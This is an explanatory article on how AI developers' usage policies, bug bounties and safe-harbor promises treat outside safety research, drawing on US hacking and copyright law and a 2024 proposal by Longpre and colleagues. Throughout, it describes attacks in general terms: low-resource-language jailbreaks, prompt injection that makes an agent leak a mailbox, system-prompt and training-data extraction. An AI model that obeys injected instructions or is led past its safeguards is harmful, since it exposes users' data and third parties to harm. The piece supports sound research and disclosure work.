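# How AI companies define the outside research they permit and protect

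## Why outside testing of AI models needs permission

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic let the public use their models under contracts that forbid much of what safety researchers need to do. Some developers offer researchers a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow certain rules. The idea comes from software security and fits AI models imperfectly.

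Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a language that few people speak. She translates questions that the chatbot refuses to answer in English, such as how to make a weapon or methods of self-harm, and counts how often it answers them. The test harms nobody, and its result is useful. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) listed low-resource languages (those with little text to train a model on) among the weaknesses that outsiders had found in models already on the market. They also doubted that a company's own safety staff could be large or varied enough to represent users all over the world. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its Transparency Hub that existing benchmarks under-represent some languages.

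If the chatbot is ChatGPT, running her test breaks the rules unless one of the exceptions that OpenAI publishes elsewhere covers her. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as weapons development and the promotion of self-harm. The first ban applies because nobody at OpenAI asked for her study. The second may apply too if a translated question gets past a refusal that held in English. OpenAI defines neither phrase there. Further down, in a passage about training rival models, it allows customers to use its models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the policy's boundaries, but it doesn't explain where benchmarking stops and safety testing starts.

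### The contract and its enforcement

A usage policy is a company's list of what users may and may not do with its models. It binds customers because the terms of service, the contract they accept when they open an account, include it by reference. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, for example, bind whoever signs up and "incorporate" the usage policies among other documents. Breaking the usage policy is therefore a breach of contract, even when the conduct is lawful. It often is lawful because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, these policies generally prohibit much more than the law does. An archived version of Anthropic's terms also forbade "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures", and that clause made no exception for people who do so in order to report it.

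Companies respond to breaches case by case. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), classifiers (programs that sort text by kind) and other automated systems look for violations, and staff may review what those systems flag. OpenAI may warn the user, limit access or terminate it, depending on how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. It may explain its decision, and the user can appeal by email. Anthropic lists warnings, strikes, suspensions and bans as possible responses, and may also modify a request automatically.

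Companies can also restrict testing less visibly by throttling an account, which means capping how many requests it can send in a given time. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reads Anthropic's policy as reserving the right to throttle or terminate access and to block or alter outputs without notice. For a study that depends on thousands of prompts, a low enough cap has the same effect as a ban. Altered outputs make test results harder to interpret. Longpre and colleagues observed that a tester who gets no harmful answer often cannot tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the question or the interface cut off the reply.

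A classifier has little besides the text to go on, and the researcher's question about weapons may be word for word what a would-be attacker would send. Losing her account would also disrupt more than this one study, since she probably needs it for other work. Longpre and colleagues, who knew of suspensions at four companies, thought the risk of suspension alone might deter many people.

Companies can also sue users. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, warned users in its 2023 terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this warning as a deterrent to research on whether the generator copies protected work.

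### The two statutes

Besides a suit for breach of contract, researchers fear two federal laws. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American statute against hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) traces it to a narrower act of 1984. The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from practically any computer on the internet by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The basic offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years with aggravating circumstances such as seeking commercial advantage.

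The act also allows private lawsuits, which matter more here. Under govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue if the case meets one of five conditions. The easiest to meet is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to the incident and assessing the damage, so a company could plausibly count the hours its staff spent investigating a suspicious account.

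Courts long disagreed about whether people violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when they use a system they are allowed to access in a way that is forbidden. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court took the narrower view. A police officer had searched a license-plate database for private profit, although he had permission to use it only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use that part of the system. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. On this reasoning, a customer with a valid account who asks a chatbot a forbidden question still has authorized access, even though the question breaks the rules. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the ruling in many respects appears to rule out CFAA liability for merely breaching terms of service.

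However, the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether contract terms, as well as technical barriers, can make access unauthorized. In 2022 a federal district court found that a person who breaches terms of service and ignores several cease-and-desist letters can lack authorization. The same year, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that such a letter made no difference where a company had collected data from a public website, but chatbots usually require an account. The language researcher seems to run little risk under the CFAA while her account is open. She would run more if she signed up again under another address after the company had banned her and told her in writing to stay away.

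Longpre and colleagues added that the threat was "not theoretical". Their AI example was OpenAI's attempt to have The New York Times's lawsuit against it dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's probing of the model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made this argument as the defendant in a copyright dispute, which falls well short of suing an academic for red teaming (testing a system by acting as an adversary would).

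The other statute, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, protects digital locks on copyrighted works. As printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, it forbids people to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a technological measure that controls access to such a work, unless the copyright owner has authorized it. A company might argue that its model is a copyrighted work, that its safeguards control access to it, and that a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block) bypasses them. This argument fits the statute awkwardly, because a refusal limits what the model will write, and the customer already has access to the model. But a researcher without a lawyer cannot be sure that a court would reject the argument.

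Section 1201 has a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires authorization from the computer's owner or operator, so it is of little use to outsiders. The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions every three years. Security researchers won one, but the Copyright Office advised against an exemption for research on bias in AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

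Liability under both statutes depends largely on the owner's consent. The CFAA punishes access without authorization, and Section 1201 punishes circumvention without the copyright owner's authority. A company that consents in advance removes most of the legal risk for researchers who test its systems, and it can do this without any new law.

### What software security worked out

Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. They often have to exploit a flaw to show that it exists, and some companies responded to academics who did so with threats and lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues cite reports of such disputes from 2001 to 2021. To address this problem, companies began publishing vulnerability disclosure policies, which set rules for testing their systems and reporting flaws. These rules cover which systems are open to testing, what data to leave alone, and how long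 to keep a finding confidential while engineers fix the flaw. In return, the company can declare that research within the rules is authorized and that it will not sue over it, a commitment known as a safe harbor. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reports of specified kinds of flaws.

Even if a company waives its own legal claims against a researcher, prosecutors can still bring charges. The Department of Justice wrote guidelines for charging CFAA cases in 2014 but released them only in 2016, after a lawsuit in which the publisher of The Intercept was a plaintiff (The Intercept, *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law*, 2016). On May 19, 2022, the department announced a revision that for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research (Marañon, *Department of Justice Revises Policy for Charging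 Cases*, 2022).

Under the Department of Justice's policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The definition of that research comes from the Register of Copyrights, who recommended it in 2021 for exemptions under Section 1201. The sole purpose of the access must be good-faith "testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The resulting information must be used primarily to make the class of device or service tested, or its users, safer. Looking for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

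Another part of the policy may help the language researcher more, since it is doubtful that bad advice in a small language counts as a "security flaw". The department also committed not to prosecute people for exceeding authorized access merely because they broke the terms of service of a website or online service open to the general public. Its announcement gives the example of someone who embellishes a dating profile against the site's rules. Typing a forbidden question into one's own chatbot account looks much like that. The protection weakens if the company expressly revokes its permission. Once the researcher has received and understood an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from the company, the department will treat her further access as unauthorized.

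The practical effect of this change is hard to judge. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, said the department had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* found it unclear how far the revision departed from existing practice. It also noted that the policy does not affect civil suits under the CFAA. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticized the same limit in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) and added that state anti-hacking laws, some of them broader than the federal one, remained in place. Defendants also cannot enforce the policy in court, because it is guidance for the department's own lawyers and creates no legal rights.

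### The promises of 2023 and the proposal of 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would encourage outside testers. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their fourth commitment, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Each company promised to reward people who responsibly reported weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors", through bounties, contests or prizes, or else to open a bug bounty it already ran to reports about AI.

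The phrase "unsafe behaviors" was broad enough to cover what a model says, not only break-ins and stolen data. The rest was narrower. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the models people were using that summer. A company could also keep the promise by adding its AI products to an existing bounty program. The commitment dealt with rewards and did not mention lawsuits or closed accounts.

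Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors addressed that omission in March 2024. They had seen social media companies use their terms of service to keep researchers out, and they wanted AI companies to commit to protecting researchers before the same practices took hold. They relied partly on conversations among themselves and with colleagues. People described withholding findings or sharing them only with close contacts, and studying milder attacks because the more dangerous ones might get them into trouble. Longpre and his co-authors acknowledged that this sample was skewed toward people who had done safety research despite the risk. It may understate the deterrent because it leaves out those who gave up, though the co-authors also stood to benefit from the protection they were arguing for.

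They asked companies for two commitments. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, the company would not take or threaten legal action against the language researcher over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy. It would make no claim under Section 1201, would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, and would waive, for that research only, the parts of its terms that conflicted with it. If somebody else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith. Their most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith.

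None of this would stop the company from closing her account. The technical safe harbor was meant to cover suspensions and other enforcement on the platform. The proposers explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this included rate limits. The wording here was softer. Companies would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts engaged in good-faith research. They would not restrict a study because it went against their interests. They would run an access program with independent and timely review, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate researchers they had penalized by mistake.

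The researcher would have duties in return, most of them taken from software security. She would test only the systems the company had opened to testing and report what she found promptly. She would keep the details to herself for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publishing them would break the law. She would not disrupt the service or invade anyone's privacy, and if she came across other people's data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies. The authors added subject matter to these rules, so that protected research would include any behavior of the model, including the kinds of output that the usage policy forbids.

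People with bad intentions might call themselves researchers to gain protection. The proposed legal promise deals with this fairly well, using an approach taken from an earlier proposal for research on social media. Protection would depend on what a person did, regardless of who they were, and they would have to justify their actions afterwards, in court if necessary. Anyone who had skipped the reporting or broken the law would not be protected. The promise also would not cover criminal liability, which matters because generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the purpose.

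That answer works less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious prompts are still coming in. The authors acknowledged that the hard part was telling researchers from attackers, and proposed two ways to handle it. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers beforehand and answer for any misuse traced to the access keys they issued, much as the University of Michigan already did for research on Meta's user data. Or companies could go on suspending accounts as before and correct mistakes through independently reviewed appeals. Under the first option, researchers would again need someone's approval, and the authors conceded that it would achieve little if companies picked only a few partners or left out their critics. Under the second, the language researcher would still lose her access and have to appeal to get it back.

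More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that accompanied the paper. They pointed out that people who study ordinary software could rely on companies' safe harbors, established disclosure practices and the Justice Department's policy, but people who study the safety of AI models had nothing comparable. Eleven months later, several of the same authors wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that companies had carried out the 2023 commitment unevenly: some paid for reports of security flaws in their AI systems, but few gave safety researchers concrete protection.

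## The line between security flaws and model behavior

Most companies' disclosure policies cover security flaws and leave out model flaws. A security flaw is a defect that lets someone reach data, accounts or functions without authorization, such as a bug that shows one ChatGPT customer another customer's conversations. A model flaw is unwanted behavior by the model, such as output that is harmful or biased or that reveals private information. If the language researcher gets the chatbot to explain methods of self-harm that it refuses to discuss in English, she has found a model flaw rather than a security flaw, because she used her own account in the ordinary way and the software around the model worked as intended.

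OpenAI (2025) draws this line in its rules for assigning CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers the security industry uses to track known flaws. A flaw in an OpenAI product qualifies only if it can compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the company's systems, software or data. Jailbreaks, hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) and other problems of "behavior or content" fall outside the policy, and OpenAI asks people to report them through other channels.

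The line can also affect researchers' legal protection. A company's promise not to sue usually covers research that follows its disclosure policy, so testing that the policy leaves out may not be covered. A company can refuse to pay for a finding and still protect the person who looked for it, but companies often call a topic "out of scope" without making clear whether they are withholding payment or protection.

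### What a survey found in 2024

Longpre and colleagues supported their proposal with an eight-point review of the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They checked whether each company offered a public API (an interface through which programs can send prompts in bulk), let researchers see more than the finished answer, and ran an access program for researchers. They also checked for legal safe harbors and for bug bounties covering security flaws. On enforcement, they checked whether each company disclosed how it enforces its usage policy, gave users a reason when it acted against them, and let them appeal.

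Several of the seven, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had bug bounties or safe harbors by then, but these covered only traditional security problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. OpenAI was a partial exception, because it had added some research on models to its safe harbor after reading a draft of the paper. Midjourney had neither a bug bounty nor a safe harbor. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the reviewers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

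The review scored companies' written policies, which are a poor guide to how often companies enforce them. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, whose models attracted much of this research, was often lax in enforcing its rules. In February 2025 Stanford HAI published the conclusion that no major developer of foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. This conclusion came from the same review of seven companies, so it isn't independent evidence. Companies have since changed some of their programs.

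### Anthropic's exclusion of red teaming

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers "technical vulnerabilities" in the company's websites, applications and other internet-facing systems. Its examples are standard web security problems, such as a misconfigured server or an input that makes a database run an attacker's commands. Most of the policy's exclusions are common in software companies' policies, such as phishing the staff, breaking into the building and overloading the servers. The two that concern AI are "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses".

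These two entries leave a safety researcher very little room. The red-teaming entry excludes her testing even if it turns up nothing, and the content entry excludes harmful answers even if she came across them by accident.

Just below the list, Anthropic welcomes reports of safety issues and jailbreaks at a separate email address and asks for enough detail to replicate them. But its safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action, covers people who research and disclose vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy excludes red teaming. On the plainest reading, if a researcher sends in a jailbreak, the promise doesn't cover the testing that produced it. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the invitation is part of the policy and the researcher accepted it. Anthropic would decide, because it applies both the exclusions and the safe harbor at its own discretion.

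Anthropic also runs a public bounty on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive and pay for reports of flaws. In the policy's May 7, 2026 version, Anthropic describes the program as focused on "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". It puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope and again offers a mailbox for them. The list of excluded findings is nearly the same as in the older policy, except that red teaming now has its own passage and Anthropic introduces the list as things "excluded from rewards". This wording is a little better for researchers, because losing a reward is less serious than losing protection. But the safe harbor is almost word for word the same, so the same doubt remains.

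Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, people it has accepted in advance can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) that extracts information on biological threats.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. As of July 2024, its rules had a warning in capital letters above and below the passage on model issues, telling readers to stop and not to skim, presumably because many people had been sending in jailbreaks. The passage ruled out reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact". Getting a model to write malicious code or explain how to do bad things did not count.

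In the same passage, OpenAI promised safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed the rules, even though it would not normally pay for such research. OpenAI thus separated protection from payment, which Anthropic's wording does not clearly do.

OpenAI has since raised its security bounty rewards. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings had more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000 before bonuses.

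On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" but do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The program is narrower than its name suggests, and most of the problems it covers involve agents, which are AI systems that act for a user by browsing, sending messages or running code.

The main category of report OpenAI accepts is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an AI system reads and the system follows them. To qualify, the planted instructions must be able to take over another person's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the behavior must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of agents performing forbidden actions on its own website at scale, and of other harmful actions by agents if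 the harm is plausible and material. Two further categories, which protect the company more directly, cover outputs that reveal proprietary information, for example about a model's reasoning, and ways around account controls, including suspensions and bans.

The 50% threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing reports they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker planted text on a web page read by 10,000 people's agents, and the text took over 20% of those agents, the attack would leak data from 2,000 people and still fall below the threshold.

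OpenAI treats all jailbreaks as out of scope, although the examples it gives are mild ones, such as a model that uses rude language or returns information anyone could find with a search engine. It directs people with more serious jailbreaks to private campaigns that it runs from time to time. It may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if the flaw creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The language researcher could meet the first condition but would struggle with the second, because fixing weak safeguards in a small language probably requires more training data and more testing, and neither is a discrete step.

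The rewards also differ greatly. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety program initially paid at most $7,500, for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that included clear recommendations for fixing them. The program follows the same rules as the security bounty, with several additions.

### What other developers accept

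Google has a category between security flaws and bad output. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. In its first scope for AI reports, published in October 2023, Google (2023) declined reports of harmful answers already available online and sent copyright complaints to a different channel. By July 2025, Google's abuse program accepted reports of prompt attacks, training data extraction and model theft but excluded jailbreaks, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

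In October 2025 Google moved these reports into a dedicated AI program, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues" as out of scope, but lists attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data as in scope, and an attacker could use prompt injection for either. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one of Google's examples of an in-scope attack, in which an injected prompt causes Google Home to unlock a door. Google apparently pays for the damage an injection does to a victim, but not for a demonstration that the model can be fooled.

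Microsoft has published the most detailed version of this approach. Its severity classification rates prompt injection by its effect. An injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops one level to important. Microsoft gives no severity rating to harmful content, which includes categories such as hate speech, self-harm and unfairness, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* pays from $250 to $30,000, but typically pays nothing for content problems or for injections that affect only the attacker. Researchers can still report content problems under the label "AI derived harm". Microsoft tells people who find a flaw in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, so a researcher who tests Copilot may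 have to deal with a second company and its rules.

Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, according to the Future of Life Institute. In its security contact file, which carried an expiry date of June 7, 2026, xAI, the company behind Grok, directs reports of product security flaws to a HackerOne bounty worth up to $20,000. Reports of prompt injection and jailbreaking go to a safety mailbox, and the file lists no reward for them.

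The table shows what each company's public reporting programs accepted, with the source and date of the wording.

| Company | Security flaws | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Other harmful output | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In scope | In scope if it hijacks a user's agent at least half the time | Out of scope | Case by case, if there is direct harm and a discrete fix | OpenAI, March 2026 |
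| Anthropic | In scope | No mention by name | Out of scope; separate mailbox | Out of scope; separate mailbox | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Google | In scope | In scope if it harms a victim's account or data | Out of scope; feedback tool in the product | Out of scope; feedback tool in the product | SecurityWeek, October 2025 |
| Microsoft | In scope | In scope if it affects someone besides the attacker | No mention by name; any harmful content usually earns nothing | Open to reports; usually no reward | Microsoft, April 2026 |
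| Meta | In scope | Only as a privacy or security issue | Out of scope | Private training data only | Future of Life Institute, July 2025 |
| xAI | In scope | Separate mailbox | Separate mailbox | No mention by name | xAI, valid to June 2026 |

### Four cases

Suppose an attacker sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the victim's AI assistant obeys them and forwards the contents of the mailbox. This is a security breach caused by a model flaw, because the model treated an outsider's text as a command. OODA Loop reports that Google gives almost exactly this case as a qualifying example. Microsoft would rate it critical or important, depending on whether the victim had to click. OpenAI would accept it in its safety bounty if it worked at least half the time.

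Anthropic's position is harder to predict. Its bounty excludes problems with model "content and responses", but an assistant that sends out the contents of a mailbox has also taken an action. In the same policy, Anthropic accepts reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, though it warns that it will probably close many of them as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix. This suggests that Anthropic treats unauthorized actions by an agent as product flaws. At xAI, the finding would belong both at the safety email address, as a prompt injection, and in the bounty, as a leak of user data.

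**A chatbot reveals its system prompt.** The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins, and users regularly try to extract it. Microsoft states that extracting its services' system prompts is not a vulnerability, whatever the method. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run bounties on its platform, lists system prompt leaks as an example of an AI security vulnerability. OpenAI's safety bounty covers flaws that expose proprietary information, which might include a system prompt. The disagreement is about secrecy. A leak does little harm if the company assumed users would eventually read the prompt, but it is a breach if the prompt contains confidential material. A researcher has to extract the prompt to find out which applies.

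**A model reproduces its training data.** A tester may get a model to output a real person's record from its training data by asking questions through the normal interface. Although she hasn't broken into anything, the record belongs to somebody else, and companies mostly treat this as a security issue. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of confidential records as important and of public records as low. It also requires that an attacker be able to be sufficiently confident in the result, which matters because models also invent plausible records. Microsoft's Copilot bounty pays up to $4,000 for an important finding and nothing for a low one. Meta also accepted the extraction of training data. Neither of Anthropic's two policies mentions training data, so its exclusion of content issues might apply.

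An employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, and a researcher suspects that it favors some names over others. She sends it thousands of applications that are identical except for the name and compares the scores. The bias appears only in the average, so no single answer proves it, and there is no data leak or failed safeguard to report. Microsoft classifies this as a fairness issue, a category that includes unequal treatment based on demographic characteristics. It may investigate such reports but usually pays nothing for them.

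The other companies handle this study less well. Of the studies discussed here, it has the weakest place in these policies, even though it looks least like an attack. Anthropic's content exclusions rule it out. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a direct path to user harm, but the people harmed here are job applicants who may never have used ChatGPT. Google refers content problems to the feedback tools inside its products. SecurityWeek says these tools collect the context of the report and details of the model used, which suits a complaint about one bad answer much better than a statistical study.

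### The companies' reasons and the reply

OpenAI's reason, given in its 2024 bounty rules, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". An engineer can correct the line of code that lets one customer see another's chats, but no single line makes a model give dangerous advice. That behavior comes from training, and changing it may take substantial research.

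Google's explanation is more specific. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its bug bounty program. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who tries it, so the harm to others is hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, which may make it impossible to prevent them all.

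Reports of bad model behavior can be hard to reproduce. The same prompt can produce different answers under identical conditions, so staff who fail to get the bad answer cannot tell whether the report is wrong or the behavior appears once in a hundred tries. Even a clear video sometimes doesn't settle the question. In July 2026, the security company Mindgard demonstrated on video a jailbreak that made Grok produce prohibited images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). When journalists tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard answered that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

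These are real obstacles to paying for jailbreaks, though companies have overcome some of them elsewhere. Google's abuse program rewards reports of risks that Google says are often inherent to a feature and call for protections against exploitation at scale, rather than the fix a security flaw would need. A flaw can therefore earn a bounty even if it has no discrete fix. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty that covers models from different companies, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, but $15,000 for extracting its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. 0DIN's task is easier than OpenAI's or Google's because it can buy a jailbreak without having to repair the model.

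Google's early results suggest that a company can manage reports about AI products when it limits their scope. In the first year, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products. According to Brown and Jaycox, about one in six led to a mitigation, a share similar to that of Google's bounty program as a whole. The program excluded jailbreaks, so these figures cannot show what would happen if Google accepted jailbreak reports. Researchers kept asking for a wider scope, and Google planned to give selected people grants to study jailbreaks.

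Researchers reply that protection is separate from payment. None of the reasons above counts against the broad safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed. If a hundred people find the same jailbreak, a company that pays per bug has to decide who found it first, but it can promise not to sue any of them. It can make that promise before anyone has reproduced the result, and even if engineers never find a fix.

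In software security, researchers often agree to keep quiet about a flaw until a patch is ready. A flaw that nobody can fix may be more important for the public to know about, because that knowledge is their main defense. For example, an employer who learns that a chatbot ranks applicants unfairly can stop using it for hiring while the developer works on the problem.

The companies' better argument for caution concerns the evidence a test produces. Someone who finds a hole in a database can usually prove it by reading one harmless record, or a record of her own, and then stopping. To prove that a model will explain how to make a weapon, a tester has to obtain at least enough of the explanation to be convincing, and she then has information the safeguard was meant to withhold. A company might reasonably hesitate to promise in advance to tolerate this from any stranger. Longpre and colleagues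 would answer that only people who follow the disclosure rules are protected, but those rules apply after the model has produced the text.

That argument applies only to weapons and to images that are illegal to create, which are a small part of what the policies exclude. A company could treat those subjects separately, as Anthropic already does with its bounty on biological threats. It is no reason to withhold protection from the hiring study, whose output is a list of scores.

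## Permission for stress testing and model vulnerability research

A few companies have published rules that cover attempts to make a model misbehave, as well as research on security flaws. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and his co-authors wrote that Cohere and OpenAI were the only developers they had reviewed with such rules. Cohere allowed outsiders to attack its models but made no promise about suing them. OpenAI made a promise but left its scope vague. Cohere's usage policy no longer contains the permission, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's promise still stands.

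### Cohere's note on adversarial attacks

Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models mainly to businesses. Its early, undated *Usage Guidelines* for developers ended with a note that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable". Stress testing means deliberately trying to make a model or its interface fail, and an adversarial attack is an input designed to cause such a failure. Testers had to immediately report any output that broke the guidelines, and they could use that output only to document the attack responsibly.

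Cohere did not limit this permission to academics, security flaws or particular subjects, so a tester could try to obtain hate speech, fraud advice or the self-harm instructions in the language researcher's study. However, Cohere at the time required every developer to describe a use case and get it approved before using the API. A researcher therefore had to either describe her attacks in the application, which in effect meant asking for permission, or use the API for something Cohere had not approved.

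The guidelines also banned "model attacks to extract personal information", and Cohere did not explain whether the note overrode this ban. Someone testing whether the model would reproduce a real person's record could cite the note as permission, but Cohere could still call the test a violation.

Longpre and colleagues did not count the note as a safe harbor, because Cohere made no commitment about legal action. The note probably still offered some protection in a dispute, since a company that has told its customers in writing that attacks are allowable would find it hard to argue that an attack within its conditions breached the contract. It offered less protection against losing an account, because Cohere kept the right to end access "at our sole discretion" for harms it had not listed.

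The usage policy on Cohere's website, dated November 21, 2024, does not include the note. Cohere now forbids customers from exploiting a vulnerability or intentionally bypassing its restrictions, "including through jailbreaking, prompt injection attacks". Under "Research Exceptions", the policy says limited exceptions are possible if Cohere has specifically authorized the research or if its Responsible Disclosure Policy permits it. Cohere's Trust Center describes the disclosure policy as rules for security research by participants in its bug bounty. That one-line description does not show whether the policy includes a promise not to sue.

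Cohere asks people whose safety research falls outside the disclosure policy to email its safety team. It does not say how it will judge a request, how long it will take to reply or whether testing may start before then. A specific authorization from Cohere would give researchers firmer permission than the old note, which was a general remark at the end of a page. But Cohere used to allow adversarial testing by default and now forbids it by default, so researchers can no longer begin on their own initiative.

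### OpenAI's promise for research on models

OpenAI changed its bounty rules in late January 2024, after reading the draft proposal for a safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues quoted the additions as "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". They thought the new wording came closer to a full legal safe harbor than any other developer's, but found its scope ambiguous.

The addition is ambiguous partly because of the word "vulnerability". In software security, it means a flaw that lets someone into a system, and in that sense the addition would cover little that the old safe harbor didn't. But OpenAI's later rules for cataloguing security flaws support a wider reading. There, OpenAI calls jailbreaks and hallucinations "AI model safety vulnerabilities", though it excludes them from the catalogue. On that reading, studying jailbreaks would be model vulnerability research.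 It is less clear whether the hiring study qualifies, because nobody attacks the model and no safeguard fails.

"Academic model safety research" might cover the hiring study, if unfair treatment counts as a safety problem. But "academic" could describe either the person or the work. Longpre and colleagues mention an artist whose tests found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". An artist has no academic post, but the tests may have been as careful as a professor's.

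By July 2024 OpenAI's bounty page was worded differently. OpenAI promised safe harbor for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". The word "academic" appeared only in the next sentence, where OpenAI said it might, in "very limited cases", reward "academic research related to model safety" and work on the disclosure of model weights or training data. Either OpenAI had revised the text since January or Longpre and colleagues had paraphrased it.

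The July wording is better for researchers. They had to be academics to be considered for a reward, but not to qualify for protection. "Model issues" is also broader than "model vulnerability", since OpenAI used it as the heading for everything related to the content of prompts and responses, including jailbreaks, malicious code and hallucinations. The language researcher's translated questions clearly belong under that heading, and the hiring study probably does too.

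Under another rule on the same page, the bounty policy took precedence over any conflicting agreement. This could matter as much as the promise, because a usage policy ban on bypassing safeguards would not apply to a study that followed the bounty rules.

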